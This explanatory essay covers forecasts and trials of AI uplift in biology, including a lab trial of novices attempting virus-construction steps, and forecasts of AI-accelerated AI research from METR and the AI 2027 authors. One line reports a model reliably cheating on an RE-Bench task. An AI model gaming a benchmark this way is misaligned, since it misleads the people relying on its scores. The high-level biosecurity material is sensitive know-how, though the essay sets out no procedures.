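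TIME headlined its report "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The reasoning is that the experts said the risk would be 1.5 percent if AI passed the benchmark, and AI has passed it, so their estimate is now 1.5 percent. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the institute, was more cautious, telling TIME that near-term AI capabilities "could meaningfully increase the risk".

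The simple inference works only for someone who has learned nothing since the survey except that AI has passed. Everyone else also knows when it passed, which model did it and what that model still can't do. These details matter because the 1.5 percent was an average over all the ways participants thought AI might pass, some of which are much more dangerous than others.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90 percent chance that only an AI able to give dangerous help can pass the test, in which case a pass implies a yearly epidemic risk of 3 percent. The forecaster gives the other 10 percent to the possibility that the test is easier for AI than it looks, in which case a pass leaves the risk at 0.3 percent. These numbers, and those in the table, are invented.

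| | Pass by March 2026 | Pass by April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass if the test is demanding | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a pass if the test is easy for AI | 60% | 30% |
| Probability, after a pass, that the test is demanding | 43% | 13% |
| Epidemic risk after a pass | 1.5% | 0.65% |

This forecaster answers the survey question with 1.5 percent. After learning that AI has passed the test by April 2025, the forecaster moves to 0.65 percent. That is higher than the estimate before the pass but less than half the survey answer, because such an early pass mostly suggests that the test was easy. The two answers are consistent, since the survey question didn't distinguish a pass within weeks from a pass a year later.

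An early date can also make a pass more alarming. It gives attackers more time to use the model before the end of 2028, and it may be evidence that AI is progressing faster than expected in all areas, including the abilities that matter for an attack. In the example, a forecaster who thought a demanding test was as likely to be passed early as an easy one would keep the probability that the test is demanding at 90 percent and arrive at a risk of 2.7 percent.

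Deciding between these views requires other evidence. AI probably succeeded on the long-form questions, which makes it less likely that the VCT alone was easy, but those questions also tested written answers. The laboratory trial described earlier supports the opposite view. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that AI did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex procedures.

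The late dates that participants gave for AI passing the test are also a reason to doubt their risk estimates, as TIME notes. If they misjudged only the speed of AI development, their 1.5 percent estimate might still be sound. But if they chose dates that were too late because they thought the test required abilities that it doesn't, the same mistake would have inflated their estimate of the risk that a pass implied.

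Later forecasts don't suggest that experts generally moved to 1.5 percent. Parry and colleagues began their survey after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, even though the target also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. But they surveyed different people, some of whom may not have known about o3's result.

The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, to see whether their estimates had risen as they had said they would. Simply repeating the survey would mix their reaction to the pass with their reaction to everything else that has happened since. It would be more informative to tell a random half of the experts only that AI had matched the best team, and to tell the other half the date and the laboratory results as well. If the first group answered about 1.5 percent and the second about 0.3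 percent, the experts would have reported their reasoning honestly in the original survey, but they would have been imagining a pass quite unlike the one that happened.

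## Did high benchmark scores mean real help in the laboratory?

By the summer of 2025, AI had matched the best team of virologists on a written test, but nobody knew whether the same models could help a beginner in a laboratory. The largest attempt to find out was a randomised controlled trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August that year. Active Site summarises the trial in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the full paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, came out in February 2026.

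The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. One was o3, which had matched the virologists. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

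Participants had five tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. The other two were accurate pipetting, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and equipment to use. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

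| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main measure, which the researchers registered in advance. Five people completed all three core tasks with the internet alone, and four did so with AI.

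The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on cell culture, where the p-value of 0.059 was just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80 percent with AI and 63 percent without. But leaving out people who dropped out can make the two groups less comparable, and running several tests raises the chance of getting a significant result by luck. People with AI also completed the cell culture task about six days earlier on average.

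The researchers also broke four of the tasks down into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps of a task follow one another, and someone who never starts fails them all, so these 21 results aren't independent evidence. A few extra people starting each task would put the AI group ahead on almost every step. When the researchers modelled how far each person got, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

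### What the result rules out

The success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times as high with AI as without it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. The researchers chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4 percent with AI, but only 6.6 percent succeeded without AI. At that rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17 percent.

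The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. The 95 percent interval calculated from the counts runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. This rules out the possibility that mid-2025 models, used this way, would enable a quarter of such novices to finish, but not that the models doubled a small chance of success.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the effect is positive. They designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. The estimate is also for a single task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all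 three by 2.9. The tasks in the trial weren't independent, though, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce a virus.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy supplies, or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they couldn't study at home or ask another person for help, and they had only 156 hours.

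### What forecasters had expected

While the trial was running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect forecasts of its outcome. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before anyone knew the results. The table shows median forecasts for completing all three core tasks and the researchers' own planning assumption.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
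|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | 2.00 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 1.98 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The 12 percent forecast for the internet group was reasonable. If the true success rate had been 12 percent, the chance of five or fewer successes among the 76 participants would have been about one in eleven. The 27 percent forecast for the AI group was much worse. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 participants would have been about one in a million.

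All the ratios forecasters expected, however, lie within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result contradicts their forecasts of how many novices would succeed with AI, but not their belief that AI might roughly double the number.

Superforecasters were the most accurate group, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although the order stayed the same more than three quarters of the time when Parry and colleagues resampled the data. Laboratory success rates were very low in both groups, so anyone who tends to give low numbers would have done well. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that knowing virology makes people worse at forecasting.

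The virologists also expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI. Their ratio of 1.33 is close to the trial researchers' pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. Their main mistake was to overestimate how well beginners would do, both with and without AI.

### From laboratory results to outbreak risk

Before the trial's results came out, the panel's median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. The median fell to 0.2 percent, with 26 forecasters lowering their estimate, 30 leaving it unchanged and nine raising it. The estimate from the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. Forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to build a virus much more sharply than their estimates of outbreak risk.

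For the imagined 2026 repeat described earlier, the median risk was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. In the middle case, AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed, but the risk only roughly doubles.

Across the three figures, risk rises almost linearly, by about 0.2 percentage points for each additional ten points of success. If that trend continues down to zero, the risk would still be about 0.2 percent when no novice can do the work. This remaining risk would come from trained scientists, governments and laboratory accidents, which novices' skill barely affects. A fivefold uplift for novices therefore need not multiply the total risk by five.

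The forecasters reacted less to the real result than to the hypothetical one. The success rate with AI was 22 percentage points below their median forecast, and their median risk estimate fell by 0.1 points. According to their answers, a success rate 20 points higher in a 2026 repeat would raise that estimate by 0.4 points.

Some of this difference is justified. Models from mid-2025 will be long out of date by 2028, so their failure is only mildly reassuring. Success in 2026 would suggest that even better models will follow. But people may also overestimate how much a piece of news would change their minds. A question that begins "suppose AI helps novices a great deal" draws attention to one route to disaster, which forecasters may then give more weight than usual.

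### Why 0.3 percent and not 1.5?

A comparison with the July 2025 study shows the same pattern. This panel's starting estimate was 0.3 percent, although AI had already met the condition under which the earlier experts had estimated 1.5 percent.

The later question is at least as broad as the earlier one, because it counts economic damage as well as deaths, and accidents as well as attacks. Its probability should therefore be equal or higher, so the wording of the target can't explain why the later figure is lower.

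The choice of panel explains little either. Superforecasters made up 30 of the 77 members, but superforecasters in the earlier study gave answers similar to the experts'. Chance is probably not the explanation, because three quarters of the later panel gave 1 percent or less. A different sample of similar people would be very unlikely to have a median of 1.5 percent.

Some of the 77 may not have known about o3's score. But before seeing the trial's results, the median member expected AI to more than double novices' success, and still put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3 percent.

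The two panels gave similar estimates of the risk if AI gave beginners hands-on ability. The earlier experts put it at 1.25 percent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and the later panel put it at 1.3 percent if half of novices with AI completed the core tasks. Influenza is harder to make than the virus in the trial, so the conditions differ, but the similar answers suggest that the panels had similar views of how practical skill affects risk. They differed over the test score. The earlier experts probably took a top score as a sign that AI could already give beginners practical help or soon would. Once AI had reached that score and beginners were still struggling, a forecaster could return to an estimate close to 0.3 percent without changing their view of practical skill.

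### Why did the models help so little?

One possible reason is that laboratory work depends on what biologists call tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Examples include knowing what healthy cells look like and how to keep a sample free of contamination. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show the hand movements.

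The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. AI also helped most clearly with this task. Assembling DNA, where AI did not help, begins with a planning step that people can do entirely at a computer.

Novices may also have used the models badly. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used it. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a picture may be the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong. The virology test avoids this difficulty because experts wrote its questions in technical language. A beginner has to notice a problem, describe it, and recognise whether the answer makes sense.

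In the trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, although they should have been if poor use were the main problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in the institute's own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model succeeded more often. Neither comparison is randomised. People who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit from using the models. Determined people may also ask more questions and be more likely to succeed anyway, which would make the models appear to help even if they didn't.

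The third explanation is that the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It focused on the planning step of the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method.

Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials. According to the notebooks, 27 of them used the wrong components in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method, which left 29 with a workable plan. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options, with the right ones among them. Only 12 of the 56 completed the task, so under that count hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

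The laboratory success rate was therefore 12 out of 29 (41 percent), rather than 12 out of 56 (21 percent). Rodriguez and colleagues call 41 percent an upper estimate, because those who planned badly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. People who recognise a sound plan are probably also more careful in practical work.

The transcripts contained frequent errors by the models. The trial's paper reported the same problem: people with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but chose the correct ones about as often. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. If so, newer models would reduce two of the three obstacles.

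But better planning advice could not have led to the result forecasters expected. Only 18 percent of the AI group produced a virus, a separate task for which staff supplied the DNA. Even if everyone had assembled their own DNA perfectly, at most 18 percent could have completed all three core tasks, below the median forecast of 27 percent.

### The same models at a computer

Many of the same models had helped novices a great deal in another study, done entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

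AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 to 17 percent, a factor of about 3.4. The figure of 4.16 quoted earlier is the corresponding odds ratio (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, above the expert virologists' average of about 22 percent.

The VCT comparison is based on only ten participants, none with a scientific background. They answered all the multiple-choice benchmarks, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Using the same people in both conditions removes differences in ability between the conditions, but another ten people might benefit more or less from AI.

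On one benchmark, a long virology design problem, participants scored 53 percent with AI and 58 percent without it, a difference that was not significant. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance, so they may not have needed a model to find or explain it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result still suggests that AI helps novices less when they already have good guidance.

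Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, which supports the explanation that people use AI badly. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. But deference can backfire in a laboratory, because one bad choice early in a procedure can spoil everything that follows, whereas a benchmark gives credit for each correct answer. If participants in the Active Site trial had accepted every plan for the DNA task, many would have spent days carrying out a wrong one.

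The UK AI Security Institute found a similar benefit for written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that used only the internet (95 percent interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute scores protocols for feasibility on a ten-point scale and has tested only selected ones in a laboratory.

The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Active Site come close to the comparison a forecaster needs, because both tested novices with models from the same period. AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks. In the laboratory, its effect on completing the core tasks was too small or too uncertain to detect. A forecaster who had used the first result to estimate the second directly would have been badly wrong, even though both measure how much AI helped people rather than how well a model scored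 on its own.

### A smaller trial with an easier task

An earlier laboratory study looks more favourable to AI, but its evidence is much weaker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) studied ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over about three days, they had to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1.

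Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had the internet but no AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26 percent of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the group without AI, but its counts for the separate attempts add up to two.

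Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the pilot measured what people could do with AI or the internet, plus occasional expert help. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because people without AI could mostly complete it. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, the tasks were so hard that almost nobody finished them all. A trial is most likely to detect uplift when a moderate share of people succeed without AI, as they did in Active Site's cell culture task.

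In early sessions of the pilot, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve this problem, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers recommend recording where people get stuck and how they use the model, because trials of this kind will seldom be large enough to give a clear overall result.

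### Other users and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a newer randomised trial of novices in a laboratory as of early December 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed and notes that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows.

Trained scientists should find it easier than novices to ask precise questions and reject bad answers. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a DNA cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. AI had not helped Active Site's novices in the same area. But OpenAI's result measures how much the procedure improved, not how much the people using it did, and professionals don't always see such benefits. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research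 but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI widely but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Benchmark designers are trying to get closer to laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from laboratory records, in which they had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their performance with one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent that found an equally good alternative could lose marks.

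OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks for a similar reason. Older benchmarks often use images that scientists selected for publication, while people working in a lab have to deal with failed experiments and unclear images. A high score on routine tasks like these would be better evidence that an AI can give useful advice than a high score on the VCT, but it would not show whether a beginner can get that advice and carry it out.

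Only another trial can measure that directly. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and companies released four leading models during its eight weeks in the laboratory. Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site says it intends to repeat the study.

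Forecasters who had seen the first result expected little change. Their median forecasts, mentioned earlier, were 7 percent for a 2026 repeat and 11 percent for 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6 to 7.5 percent. The forecasters made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis.

A rough calculation shows how much the reanalysis could matter. If newer models had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41 percent of them had then assembled the DNA, about 25 people would have completed that task instead of 12. In the trial, four of those 12 completed all three core tasks. If the same proportion of the 25 had done so, about eight of the 77 people with AI would have completed all three, or 11 percent.

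Both assumptions are generous, because people who succeeded with poor advice were probably more capable than the rest. But the calculation reaches the forecasters' figure for 2030 by correcting only one kind of mistake, which 2026 models have already mostly stopped making. In a trial of the original size, the difference between 7 and 11 percent is about three people, so a repeat would need more participants to show which figure was closer.

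## What do coding benchmarks say about the speed of AI research?

AI companies build new models largely by writing code and running experiments, so a model that does this work well can help build its successor. Forecasters therefore want to know when high scores on coding benchmarks will mean faster AI research. The best-known attempt to predict this is the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

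*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human engineer on 5 percent of its computing power. The system doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

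### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's "benchmarks and gaps" method starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster. Each task has a continuous score that people and AI agents can check as they work. The method uses five of the tasks, because models could do well on one by luck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on another. Human experts had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI system in early 2025 scored about 0.6.

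The first step is to forecast when AI will saturate the benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which is higher than about 95 percent of human attempts. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reached that level in 2026. Jurkovic's 80 percent interval for saturation ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

The second step is to list what such a system would still lack. Lifland and Jurkovic turned each gap into a milestone that adds one requirement to the milestone before it. The third step is to estimate how long AI would take to close each gap if progress continued at its 2024 pace. Two forecasters from FutureSearch also gave estimates. The table shows medians in months, with Lifland's 80 percent intervals in brackets.

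| Added requirement | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long software projects, with tests to check the code | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Much larger codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
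| Superhuman speed and low cost | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |

The last step adds the gaps by simulation. Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months, but the median of the total is probably higher. Suppose two gaps could each take 1, 3 or 9 months with equal probability. Each has a median of 3 months, but if they are independent, the median of their sum is 10 months, not 6, because one long gap is enough to make the total long. The simulation also assumes that the gaps are positively correlated. If the two gaps in this example always took the same time, the chance of an 18-month total would rise from one in nine to one in three.

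The simulation then converts months at the 2024 pace into calendar time, with AI speeding up research more as AI gets closer to the target. Lifland assumed that algorithms would improve 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder. Since he and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, the overall pace would be 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 = 4.75 times the old one. Finally, the simulation subtracts a few weeks or months because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

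The simulated median was December 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. Lifland suspected that the model left things out and gave 2030 as his overall forecast.

The method is a chain of conditional forecasts, in which each estimate is of the time AI will take to get from one milestone to the next. Every milestone includes the one before it, so AI can't reach them out of order. If A is one milestone and B is the next, then for any date P(B|not A) is zero and P(B) is P(A) × P(B|A). The chain has eight steps, counting the saturation of RE-Bench. If each had a 90 percent chance of being complete by some date, given the ones before, the chance of a superhuman coder by then would be 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. The whole forecast is also conditional on no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supplies.

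### Objections and corrections

One objection is that most of the numbers are guesses. Lifland and Jurkovic had data on time horizons and on costs, but they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. In December 2025 they added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, and argued that there is too little evidence to avoid this.

The forecasts differed most on the gap for work without tests, with medians of 3, 6 and 18.3 months. FutureSearch noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Real research seldom provides a score to check. Lifland said benchmark progress had repeatedly surprised him, but its effects on real work had been smaller than he would have expected.

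A more technical objection concerns how fast time horizons grow. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that AI completes with a given success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40 to 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings then fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The pseudonymous critic titotal pointed out in 2025 that such a curve gives an early date almost regardless of where it starts. Lifland replied that nobody should assume this kind of growth at very short horizons, and he changed the model so that such growth becomes more likely as horizons lengthen. He also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may be easier than going from one day to two. The assumption affects the benchmarks-and-gaps method less than a simpler model that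 only extends the time-horizon trend.

Other corrections moved the dates more. In May 2025, partly at Peter Johnson's suggestion, Lifland made changes that moved his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change took better account of diminishing returns to research. In December he and Jurkovic reported a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the target. In their example, the speed-up at the halfway point should have been 1.87-fold, but the code produced 3.06. The error had made the median about nine months too early.

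In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Later data raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

### From time horizon to uplift

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, was still basing its forecasts on time horizons. Its target was now an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

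Nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have. In 2025, Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, with an 80 percent interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was six weeks. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, going from the low end of Lifland's interval to the high end would take more than five years. The forecasters also disagreed about whether the doublings would keep getting faster.

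In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The group gave uplift the most weight because the forecasters disagree much less about what uplift an automated coder would provide than about what time horizon it would have. They also expected uplift to grow more steadily, so the forecast would depend less on the shape of its growth curve.

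The simplest version of the uplift model assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed due to AI, keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months to target = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. With these values, uplift would reach the target in 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, in the spring of 2028.

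The revenue model assumes that a leading company's annual revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easy to count and shows that customers value the models for real work. But it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for its customers, none of which is strong evidence about research. The AI Futures Project also had to guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would earn.

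### Developers who felt faster

Uplift is closer to the target than time horizon, but harder to measure. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised controlled trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

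| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the trial | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The result's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent more time with AI. In the biology trial described earlier, the forecasters' ratio was at least compatible with the data, but here all the groups got the direction wrong. Even the developers who had just done the work thought AI had saved them time. The result applies to experts using the tools of early 2025 on code they knew well. It could easily have been different for beginners or on new projects.

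METR then began a larger study in August 2025 and released new data around the time of its *February 2026 progress report*. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI (a speed-up of roughly 1.2 times), and new recruits took about 4 percent less (roughly 1.04 times), but both confidence intervals included the possibility of no effect. METR thought these figures understated the speed-up because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they wanted to do with AI.

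Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the study. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 20 percent of the total time, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be zero. A developer who supervises several agents at once also can't easily say how long each task took.

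Companies can ask their staff about uplift instead, but the first trial shows that their answers may be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk, criticising its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things. By April 2026, the typical answer in Anthropic's internal surveys was a coding uplift of 4x, compared with the 1.04x to 1.2x that METR measured.

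### Longer tasks, wider error bars

Time horizons have become harder to measure too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of test tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Changing the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023, from 165 days to 131.

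In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called this much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. That estimate has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks.

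METR released results from new and harder tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours was therefore close. Going from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would be much slower than the reported rate, but the two figures come from different tasks and the 12-hour figure was very uncertain.

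The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more reliable than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that those between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

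Models usually matched or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, but they did worse on tasks that required judgement and whose answers a computer couldn't check. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like fixing a program, and developers can't easily train models for it because success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

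By May, AI's time horizon at 80 percent success had almost reached 3.4 hours, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecast for the end of 2026. If it also doubles every 3.6 months from then on, it will be about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the forecast.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence about research speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR interview staff and see internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

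Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, although METR did report finding no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

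Eighty percent of a twofold acceleration, on a multiplicative scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this figure for the acceleration due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4 percent. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That forecast may still have been right, because the same calculation at the bottom of METR's range gives 1.3^0.8, or about 1.23.

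Lifland and colleagues now forecast when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
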